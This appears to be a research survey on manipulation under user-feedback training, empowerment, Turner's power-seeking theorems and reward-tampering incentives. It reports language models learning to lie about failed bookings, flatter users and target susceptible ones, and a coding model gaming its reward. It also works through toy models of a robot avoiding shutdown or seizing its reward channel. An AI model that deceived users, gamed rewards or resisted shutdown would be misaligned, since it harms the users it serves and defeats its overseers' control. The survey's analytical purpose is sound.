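Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is trained to win users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models in four settings. They labeled the conversations that users rated especially well or badly, trained the model on those labels, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

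| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | Advice that led to an enjoyable experience | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
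| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The therapy-style and political conversations lasted only one turn, so the model earned its reward by pleasing users as they already were. The booking and advice settings are better tests of influence over people because the model changed what users knew or did before they rated it.

In the next experiment, only some of the therapy-style users were willing to reward harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave the rest appropriate advice. The result held without any statement that the susceptible users were gullible. Any model that can tell what each user will reward gets the most reward by treating users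 differently.

The safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Adding standard safety examples made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they formed 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of this filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) often showed no change after the harmful training, though adding the safety examples improved the scores.

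Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But they decided what the simulated users would reward, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two turns. Their experiments convincingly show what training does when some people reward harmful replies, but don't measure how many real people do.

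### Evidence from real users

Some users give high ratings to conversations that could distort their judgment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgments, often with regret.

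Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that stands in for human judgment during training, that had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the share of distorting replies did not change much, so raw approval looks like the riskier signal. However, users chose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

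In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its automated tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked the model, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. Because the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

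OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But it would also reward a model for gradually changing the users themselves, the incentive that short-sighted training is supposed to hide.

The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to get away with gaming the reward among real users, who have work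 to finish. This is plausible for code, because users can see whether it runs, but less so for personal advice, because a user may never find out that it was bad.

Meta has been more cautious about this signal. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how the company trained 15 generations of chat characters to hold people's attention. The best new model raised the depth of engagement by 19.4%. The main reward came from the judgments of trained annotators. The team used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue chatting only to select training examples, and they consider it an open question how to use such signals in reinforcement learning.

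Annotators can also favour agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a mathematical model with unlimited data to argue that sycophancy comes from the human preferences themselves, not from errors in modelling them. Agreement is fairly easy to penalise if it can be detected reliably, but it isn't clear how much of the benefit of human feedback would remain.

The 2024 finding is now stronger, because real users do sometimes reward replies that could harm them, and training on such ratings probably worsened a model that a major company released. But none of these later studies trained a model on real people's approval and then checked whether it targeted the susceptible ones, so the claim about targeting still rests on simulated users.

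### Telling service from manipulation

A natural objection is that these systems are supposed to please their users. People want a recommender to learn their tastes, and a chatbot may get high ratings because it is good. If so, it is wrong to call the system's influence "tampering", since it is doing its task well.

Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a precise test, which compares the policy a recommender has learned with the one it would have learned if its recommendations couldn't affect users' later preferences. If the two ever differ, the recommender is exploiting user tampering. In their simulation, the test flags the right-wing articles shown to left-wing users. But it would also flag a language course that begins with songs because they make learners enjoy the later lessons, and it would miss a single flattering reply, which gets a thumbs-up before any later preference matters.

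Sharma and colleagues instead look at the effect on the person. They define an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less faithful to their values. This definition includes flattery but excludes the language course.

Both ideas fit a simpler criterion: a system serves a person if they would still give it good feedback after learning what it did and why, and otherwise it manipulates them. The false booking fails because the traveller would withdraw the good feedback on discovering the truth at the airport. The polarising news feed probably fails too, since few readers would approve of a service that chose articles to harden their views. The manager would probably still approve of the short note about cleaning fluids. The verdict on the mislabelled computer depends on whether the human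 had agreed to that sort of test.

The criterion is harder to apply when the influence has already changed the person who has to judge it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system slowly shifts what people want towards its own goals while appearing to serve them. Those people may sincerely approve, just as users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. The relevant judgment is the one they would have made beforehand with accurate information, which no rating collected afterwards can provide.

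Researchers can get some of the missing evidence by studying the system's methods as well as the results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it changes participants' beliefs and behaviour. The two measures can differ because manipulative tactics may fail and honest arguments may also persuade people. When designing a system, Krueger and colleagues would remove its incentive to change people's preferences, but wouldn't give it an incentive to keep those preferences fixed, because people should remain free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

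## Empowerment and Turner's power-seeking theorems

The arguments for tampering so far start from a particular goal, such as a high count or a user's approval. Researchers have also left the goal open and measured how much an agent could do from its present situation. Empowerment measures an agent's control over its own sensor readings. Alexander Turner's work measures how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions, and produced the best-known theorems about power-seeking.

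### Control measured in bits

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a single measure of how good a situation is for an agent. They wanted it to work for any animal or robot, so that nobody would have to design a new measure for each task. The measure, called empowerment, is the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its later sensor readings.

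The definition treats the agent as someone sending a message to itself. The actions are the signal it sends, the later reading is the signal it receives, and the world is the cable between them. Information theory has a standard quantity, mutual information, for how much the received signal reveals on average about the one sent. Empowerment is the highest mutual information the agent could achieve, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

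empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is the sensor reading after the last action, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose A. The measure therefore depends on what the agent could do rather than on what it actually does.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. An agent that senses its position on an open grid, and can stay put or move in four directions, can bring about five readings in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In two steps it can reach 13 squares, which gives 3.70 bits. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has an empowerment of log₂ 1, which is 0. The cleaning robot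 has 2.32 bits if it can make the camera's count any of five values, and 0 if the camera freezes.

Noise reduces empowerment. Suppose the robot has two actions, one that should produce a low count and one a high count. With a perfect camera, the robot has 1 bit of empowerment. If the camera reports the wrong count 10% of the time, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits.

Effects also count toward an agent's empowerment only if the agent can perceive them. In Klyubin and colleagues' grid, empowerment over five steps was 5.93 bits without a box. A box that the agent couldn't move slightly lowered the empowerment of an agent close to it, because it blocked some routes. When the agent could push the box and see where it went, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of agent and box positions gave a different sensor reading. When the agent could push the box but not see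 it, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere.

The argument that empowerment serves many goals relies mostly on examples. Klyubin and colleagues mention money, social status among chimpanzees, and the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves usually does better. Their rule of thumb for an agent that doesn't know what it will need is "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Salge and colleagues add that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an agent that maximised empowerment would avoid dying.

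Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, give a better reason, which concerns learning. An agent that earns reward for novelty can get stuck watching television static, because static is always new. An agent that earns reward for empowerment gets none from static, because its actions don't change it. So it looks for things it can control, which are likely to be useful later. For example, an infant who discovers that a stick can move other objects can later use it to pull a toy within reach.

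None of this proves that more empowerment is better for any given goal, and Salge and colleagues describe their main claims as hypotheses. They point out that an agent maximising empowerment won't go to a desired goal state if it would have little empowerment there. For example, a robot that maximises empowerment would never finish a job that ends with parking itself in a locked cupboard.

Empowerment, measured in bits, can also include control over things that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares a person's empowerment with the probability that the person would attain each of various goals by pursuing it. The paper proves that a strong enough ability to attain goals guarantees some empowerment, but that the reverse doesn't hold. A control panel with a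 thousand wallpaper colours and no other settings offers about ten bits, while a single switch that starts or stops the cleaning offers one. An assistant that maximised the manager's empowerment would install the wallpaper panel. In simulations of random environments, the paper's measures were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

### Varying a reading and fixing it

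If the cleaning robot glues a photograph of ten clean tiles over the lens, the count will be ten whatever the robot does next. The robot receives the highest possible reward at every step, but its empowerment through the camera is zero. It would therefore have a reason to use the glue if it maximised reward, but a reason not to if it maximised empowerment.

The second robot still wouldn't reliably protect the camera. Suppose it had eleven photographs, showing from zero to ten clean tiles, and could hold any of them in front of the lens. It could then produce any of eleven readings in one step, which is 3.46 bits compared with 2.32 from sweeping, so it would value the photographs for the same reason it avoided the glue.

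In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv define what an agent does solely by what it perceives, so a false reading counts as much as a true one. They also note that an agent can increase its empowerment by modifying its own sensors and actuators, as well as by moving to a better place. If eyes take a lot of energy to run, an animal evolving for empowerment in total darkness would lose them. But if the animal could produce a flash and see it, it would keep both its eyes and its ability to flash, even if the flash had no other use.

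"Control over inputs" can therefore mean being able to vary a reading or to hold it constant, and these two abilities can conflict. Reward tampering usually involves holding the reading constant.

### Describing options before choosing rewards

Empowerment does not depend on rewards. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted a measure that connects an agent's options to its rewards. They hoped to settle a dispute between some researchers who expected intelligent agents to seek resources and power and others who thought this fear came from imagining human instincts in machines. The published version dates from 2021, so later work often refers to the 2021 theorems.

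The paper starts with an MDP that has no reward function. In its main example, an agent has three exits to choose from:

- One exit leads to a dead end, where the agent stays for ever.
- Another leads to a left-hand room with two spots, L1 and L2. The agent can stay at L1 as long as it likes, but if it steps to L2 it has to return to L1 on the next step.
- The last leads to a right-hand room with two spots, R1 and R2. The agent can stay at either, or move between them.

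The agent can't leave a room after entering it.

Turner and colleagues use visit distributions to describe what the agent can do from a given state. A visit distribution lists how often the agent will be in each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted. With γ at 0.9, an agent that stays at L1 forever makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to L1. If it alternates between L1 and L2 instead, it makes 5.26 discounted visits to L1 and 4.74 to L2. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of discounted visits multiplied by reward. If the reward is 0.4 at L1 and 0.8 at L2, staying has a value of 4 and alternating has a value of about 5.9.

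The set of visit distributions available from a state describes the agent's options there, whatever the rewards are. The dead end has one option, and L1 has two, staying and alternating. R1 has three, because the agent can stay there, move to R2 and stay, or alternate between the two. Alternating between R1 and R2 is never the only best plan, because staying in whichever state gives more reward is at least as good. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated, and their theorems can ignore some of them.

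### The POWER formula

POWER is the average, over many reward functions, of the best value the agent could achieve from a state. For a state s and a discount rate γ,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward the agent gets by following the best policy for a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for its current state. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

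Suppose the reward for each state comes from a separate, even draw between 0 and 1. In the dead end the agent collects the same reward for ever, so its POWER is the average of one draw, which is 1/2. At R1 it can settle wherever the reward is higher, and the higher of two draws is 2/3 on average. L1 comes between them. When L2 pays more, the agent can alternate, but it collects the better reward only on every other step. Its POWER is

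(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

which is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

| State | Options worth using | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dead end | Stay | 0.50 |
| L1 | Stay, or alternate with L2 | 0.59 |
| R1 | Stay, or move to R2 and stay | 0.67 |

In the paper's terms, one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Going right therefore seeks more POWER than going left, whatever the agent's reason.

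A far-sighted agent's POWER depends mostly on what the agent can't undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can reliably move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

The formula also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. Some policy would pick next week's winning lottery ticket, so by the formula, everyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses the policy the agent would actually find. In this version, an agent can gain power by learning about the world. Suppose an environment has five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by choosing one particular action out of an astronomical number. With rewards drawn uniformly between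 0 and 1 and γ at 1, an agent acting at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the final states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6.

Turner and colleagues think POWER measures control better than empowerment does. Empowerment requires a choice of how many steps to look ahead, and in one of their small environments its value keeps alternating between odd and even numbers of steps. They accept that a modified version of empowerment might avoid such problems. More important for the question of inputs, empowerment concerns sensor readings, while POWER concerns states of the world. An agent in an ordinary MDP always knows which state it is in, so a robot with a photograph glued over its lens can have no empowerment through the camera and still have a lot of POWER.

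### What "most reward functions" means

The figures for the three states depend on the even draw. If the dead end has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the dead end has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim that didn't depend on such choices, so they counted rearrangements of the rewards.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with a version of the video game Pac-Man simplified to three final outcomes: the player dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. The player's goal gives these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders.

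| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Best outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two of the six cases and staying alive in the other four. Any three different numbers would give the same result.

The general definition works the same way. It starts with any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, and considers every version produced by shuffling which states get which rewards. "Most" versions favour one option over another if, for every starting point, at least as many versions strictly favour it as strictly favour the alternative. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half. The definition also counts every version equally, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it, which is one of the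 main objections raised by the theorems' critics.

### The swapping proof and the theorems

The proof depends on what Turner and colleagues call a copy. State A's options contain a copy of state B's if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns B's options into some of A's. In the example, swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns staying at L1 into staying at R1, and alternating in the left-hand room into alternating in the right-hand room. The agent at R1 can do both, and it can also settle at R2.

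We can exchange the rewards of any reward function in the same way, and the table shows two examples. The last two columns give the best discounted average reward per step the agent can get after starting at L1 or R1, with γ = 0.9.

| Rewards at L1, L2 | Rewards at R1, R2 | Best from L1 | Best from R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.2, 0.6 (exchanged) | 0.9, 0.3 (exchanged) | 0.41 | 0.90 |
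| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.1, 0.7 (exchanged) | 0.2, 0.8 (exchanged) | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In the first example, L1 is better than R1 until the rewards are swapped, and then R1 is better. The swap reverses the order whenever L1 is better. After it, the agent at R1 can follow every plan it could previously follow from L1, for the same rewards, so R1 is now worth at least as much as L1 was. The agent at L1 can follow only some of the plans it could previously follow from R1, so L1 is now worth at most what R1 was. Swapping again restores the original rewards, so no two reward functions have the same partner, and each one that favors L1 is paired with its own that favors R1. In the second example, R1 is better both before and after the swap, which is how more reward functions can favor R1 than L1.

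Proposition 6.6 is the general result about states. If the options at one state contain a copy of the non-dominated options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions of rewards, at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. If the first state also has a non-dominated option left over, as R1 does, then for every γ strictly between 0 and 1 it is false that the second state has at least as much POWER as the first for most distributions.

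Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, where the options that follow the first contain a copy of those that follow the second. For most distributions, the first action leads to at least as much POWER as the second if the agent can't return to its starting point after taking the second. The first is also optimal at least as often if the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them, or an action with the same effect. These results also hold at every discount rate, and they apply to the choice between the two rooms.

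Very few real situations match this exactly. Adding one step of corridor in front of the right-hand room would make the agent reach every spot in it a step later. Discounting would then reduce the weight of those visits, so they would no longer match the visits to the left-hand room. The proof would fail, even though going right would still leave more options open.

Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem by setting γ to 1, where the paper ranks policies by long-run average reward, so the time spent reaching a state doesn't matter. The theorem compares sets of patterns the agent could repeat forever, such as staying at R2 or alternating between L1 and L2. If one set contains a copy of another, then for most reward functions the best pattern is at least as likely to be in the first set. The theorem also requires that the two sets share no states with any other non-dominated pattern.

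| Result | What it compares | Condition | Discount rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposition 6.6 | POWER of two states | One state's options contain a copy of the other's non-dominated options | 0 to 1 |
| Proposition 6.9 | Two actions, by POWER and by how often each is optimal | The options after one action contain a copy of those after the other, with no way back (for POWER) or no other route (for optimality) | 0 to 1 |
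| Theorem 6.13 | Two sets of long-run patterns, by how often each contains the best | One set contains a copy of the other, and neither shares states with the remaining non-dominated patterns | 1 only |

A companion result compares POWER when the discount rate γ is 1. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so if one action strictly seeks more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues don't prove the same for how often an action is optimal, leaving that to future work.

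### Shutdown and detours

A corollary of Theorem 6.13 applies when there are at least two states in which an agent could stay forever. For any one of these states, under most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward does at least as well by ending up somewhere else. For example, a robot might pass through the exact centre of a lobby but would tend not to stay there forever, because there are many other places it could stay.

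Models of an agent's task usually represent shutdown as a state with no exit, so an agent whose best long-run pattern is elsewhere has to avoid being switched off. If an agent could settle in any of 100 states, including shutdown, and the reward for each were drawn independently from the same distribution, shutdown would be best for only 1% of reward functions. Turner and colleagues make the same point about the full game of Pac-Man, where the player can reach thousands of long-run patterns by staying alive but only one by dying immediately.

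From this, Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. The conjecture goes well beyond the theorems, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that they don't argue for it at length. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking would disempower other agents.

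Optimal agents don't always seek POWER, even though POWER measures how well they can do. In the paper's counterexample, an agent can go north to a state from which it could settle in any of three places, or north-east to a state from which it could settle in only two of them. With uniformly drawn rewards and a γ of 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern state has a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, those in which the extra place is best. For the other two-thirds, the agent can reach the best place more directly by going north-east.

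The cleaning robot would face the same choice if it could fetch a master key before starting work. The key would open every room, but fetching it would waste time if the room it most wanted to sweep was already open. Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13 exclude such cases by requiring that taking one option rules out the states reachable through the other.

### Decision-makers that don't maximise reward

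The Pac-Man count requires only that swapping the values of death and a fruit changes what the player ends up with. The player need not maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli therefore consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome.

They call a procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single rearrangement turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. Pairing the votes as before shows that at least as many settings favour B as favour A.

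They also prove the stronger result that if n different rearrangements all have this effect and always produce different settings, at least n times as many settings favour B. Death in the simplified Pac-Man can trade places with the cherry or the apple, so n is 2, which matches the four cases against two. If death could trade places with any of 99 other outcomes in this way, at least 99 times as many settings would favour survival as death. Turner (2022) concludes in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows as more power is at stake.

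The definition covers some very different procedures:

| How the player chooses | Retargetable from death to survival? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the outcome with the highest value | Yes | Survives in four of the six arrangements |
| Picks an outcome at random | Yes, trivially | Survives two-thirds of the time under any setting |
| Dies if a number from 1 to 6 is set to 1, otherwise survives | Yes | Survives under five of the six settings |
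| Always dies | No | Never survives |

The result assumes little about motives. The random player counts as tending to seek power, even though it doesn't stay alive because of what it could do afterwards. When applied to a player that maximises value, the theorem supports the claim that an ideal agent would seek power under most settings, but when applied to the random player, it shows only that survival is more common than death.

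Turner and Tadepalli want to apply the idea to training. Here the setting is the reward function that the engineers choose, and the outcome is what the trained policy does. They start with the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that was notoriously difficult for reinforcement learners. The player can go down, left, right or up, or jump. A procedure that takes the action with the highest immediate reward is retargetable from "down" to each of the other four actions, so at least four times as many settings favour one of those four as favour "down".

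Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more powerful. This is plausible because a useful method is one that can teach an agent to do whatever its designers reward. But a real learner can fail to be retargetable. If a robot never discovers the lobby during training, moving the reward there won't make it go there. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that a trained agent's goal may differ from its reward function, which matters for Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár's later work on the same model.

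### From open options to control over feedback

None of these theorems includes a reward channel. In the 2021 model, as in any ordinary MDP, the agent receives exactly the reward assigned to its state, so the intended and observed rewards can't differ. To reach a conclusion about tampering, someone has to add the channel to the model and show that controlling it leaves the agent with more options or earns it more reward.

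Suppose the cleaning robot's state includes its lens, and the robot can settle on any of ten arrangements of the floor, with the lens either clear or permanently covered by the glued photograph. That makes twenty final states. With rewards drawn uniformly and γ at 1, the robot's POWER is 20/21, or about 0.95, while the lens is clear. Once it glues the photograph on, only ten final states remain and its POWER falls to 10/11, or about 0.91. By Proposition 6.6, keeping the lens clear gives at least as much POWER for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase for the same reason.

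But ten of the twenty final states have the photograph in place, so one of those ten is the best for half of all reward functions. Counting the final states therefore shows no general tendency for or against tampering in the end. The robot in the earlier examples had a reason to tamper because its particular reward function gives the maximum to every state with the photograph in place. That reason comes from rewarding a camera's count, and a theorem about most reward functions can't establish it.

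The 2021 model also leaves out the value of accurate inputs, because the agent always knows its state. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, fills part of this gap. He replaces the MDP with finite decision trees, in which a series of choices leads to a final outcome, and he allows any ranking of the outcomes. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose one branch over another if the first offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the second does, plus others.

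Free information expands an agent's options in this way. In the earlier example, where the spill is on either tile three or tile eight, a robot with a dusty lens has to pick a tile blindly. With a clear lens, it can still do that, but it can also go to the tile with the spill or deliberately avoid it. Tarsney treats survival similarly, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. His result supports wiping the lens, at least when the robot gives up nothing by doing so. It doesn't support covering the lens, because the agent's goals in his model concern outcomes and not the readings themselves.

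The shutdown result applies more directly to influence over feedback. Suppose the manager will switch the robot off permanently if the evening report shows a count below five. For most reward functions, a robot that maximises its long-run average reward has a reason to stay on, and therefore to keep the count at five or above. It could sweep or tape up the photograph, and the theorem doesn't imply a preference for either. A robot that cared about the floor would want to sweep anyway, but one that cared only about polished windows would save time by using the photograph, as long as the manager was unlikely to notice.

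## How discounting, time horizons and reward limits change the incentive

Turner's shutdown result concerns agents that maximise long-run average reward, for which temporary delays don't matter. Most agents discount future reward or stop after a fixed time, which can make control less worthwhile because it usually takes time to gain. For the cleaning robot, taping a photograph over the lens was the best plan when the discount factor γ was 0.9 but worse than sweeping when γ was 0.5. A small model shows when gaining control becomes the better plan.

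### How patient an agent has to be

Suppose the robot can earn r at every step by sweeping, where the maximum reward is 1. Alternatively, it can spend k steps taking over the camera, during which it earns nothing, and then receive 1 at every step for ever. (The numbers here are illustrations and don't come from a real system.) Sweeping is worth r/(1 − γ) and taking control is worth γᵏ/(1 − γ), so control pays when

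γᵏ > r

With r at 0.8 and k at 10, γ has to be above 0.978. A robot that doesn't discount but stops after T steps earns rT by sweeping and T − k by taking control. Control then pays when

T > k/(1 − r)

which is 50 steps for the same r and k.

| Honest reward per step (r) | Steps to gain control (k) | Control pays if γ is above | Without discounting, control pays if the episode is longer than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
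| 0.5 | 10 | 0.933 | 20 steps |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.800 | 5 steps |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.978 | 50 steps |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.998 | 500 steps |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.995 | 200 steps |

Designers can therefore weaken the incentive by making control slower to gain, or by giving the agent close to the maximum reward for its intended task. Better locks may not help for long, because a more capable agent needs fewer steps to gain control. If γ is 0.95, a robot that needs ten steps to take the camera should keep sweeping, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. If it learns to take the camera in four steps, it should do so with the same γ, since 0.95⁴ is about 0.81.

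*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that comparing two actions in this way shows which is better, but not that it is the best available. With a constant γ, a third plan, sweeping first and taking control later, is never better than both others. Other kinds of discounting can make waiting the best plan. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* recommends weighting the reward at step t by 1/t², which makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older. With r at 0.8 and k at 10, a robot that discounted like this would do best to sweep for 84 steps, behaving exactly like a robot with no interest in the camera, and then take the camera over.

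### Security when the reward can't rise

If honest work already earns the maximum reward of 1 per step, taking control can't raise the reward and only wastes the ten steps it takes. But suppose each step also carries a 1% risk that something cuts off the reward permanently, such as the manager scrapping the robot. This risk still applies during the ten steps of taking control, but not afterwards. Honest work is now worth 1/(1 − 0.99γ), and control is worth (0.99γ)¹⁰/(1 − γ).

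| γ | Honest work | Taking control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 81.8 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 895.4 |

The robot starts to prefer control over honest work when the discount factor γ reaches about 0.976. Honest work is never worth more than 100, however patient the robot is, because the reward lasts only 100 steps on average. The value of control has no such limit. An agent can therefore have a reason to take control of its feedback without wanting to change any readings. For example, it might leave the camera alone and keep the manager away from the off switch.

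In this model, the takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the robot with nothing, the takeover would need a success rate above 61% to be worth more than honest work at a γ of 0.99. The designers could also make honest work safer. If the risk were 0.1% per step instead of 1%, honest work would be worth 91.0 at that γ and control only 89.5, so the robot should keep sweeping. But some of the risk may come from the manager's freedom to switch the robot off, which the designers probably want to keep.

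Subtracting 1 from every reward would remove the robot's reason to protect itself, but it would give a robot that did imperfect work a reason to seek shutdown.

### Looking only one step ahead

When γ is 0, γᵏ is also 0 for any k of at least 1, so an agent never has a reason to work towards control. Turner and colleagues describe the same limit in their own model, where an optimal agent goes to whichever next state has the highest reward. In their example, three exits each lead to a single next state. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, each exit is equally likely to be best, however many options lie beyond it.

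How much an agent discounts future rewards changes which option is likely to be best. When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 1, the right-hand room is best for about 47% of reward functions, the left-hand room for 29% and the dead end for 24%.

A state can still have high POWER when γ is 0. Turner shows that, when rewards are drawn independently and transitions are deterministic, the action that seeks the most POWER at γ = 0 leads to the state with the most possible next states. A fully myopic agent has no reason to choose that action, since it ignores everything after the state it is about to enter.

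None of this protects against tampering that produces reward immediately. If the robot can hold up the photograph and collect the false reward in the same step, k is 0 and γᵏ is 1, so tampering beats any honest reward below the maximum. Myopia removes the reason to spend time gaining control, but a robot already standing next to the camera with the photograph still has a reason to tamper.

### Rewards with a cap, an end or a price

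A cap on the reward for each step doesn't remove the incentive to seek control. The model caps each reward at 1, and control increases the agent's total reward by letting it reach the cap more often or stay there longer. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* also limits rewards to between 0 and 1, and still predicts that an ordinary reward maximiser will seize control to receive the maximum reward for the rest of its life.

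A goal that the agent can satisfy once and for all weakens the incentive much more. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and notes that survival helps a coffee-fetching agent only until the coffee arrives. Such an agent has no long stream of later rewards to make taking control worthwhile.

A more certain reward can still be worth a longer wait. Say the robot gets a single reward of 1 for a clean floor. Sweeping takes four steps and works 95% of the time, while taking control takes ten steps and secures the reward 99.9% of the time. Sweeping is worth 0.95γ⁴ and taking control is worth 0.999γ¹⁰, so taking control is better if γ is above 0.992. An agent that doesn't discount would always take control. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about an agent that keeps building defences against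 tiny risks is an extreme version of this.

Penalizing effort can stop an agent from seeking certainty forever. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 2% chance that it missed a spot, and each check halves that chance. The checks are worth 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on. Without a penalty, the robot has a reason to keep checking indefinitely, but with a penalty of 0.003 per check, it should stop after two.

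A penalty for gaining control is less effective when the takeover increases reward permanently. If the robot in the first model lost 1, equal to the maximum reward, for every step it spent gaining control, the γ it needed would rise only from 0.978 to 0.990, and the shortest episode in which control is worthwhile would rise from 50 steps to 100. A penalty for keeping control would be stronger because it would never end, but a robot that controlled its reward channel might be able to delete the penalty.

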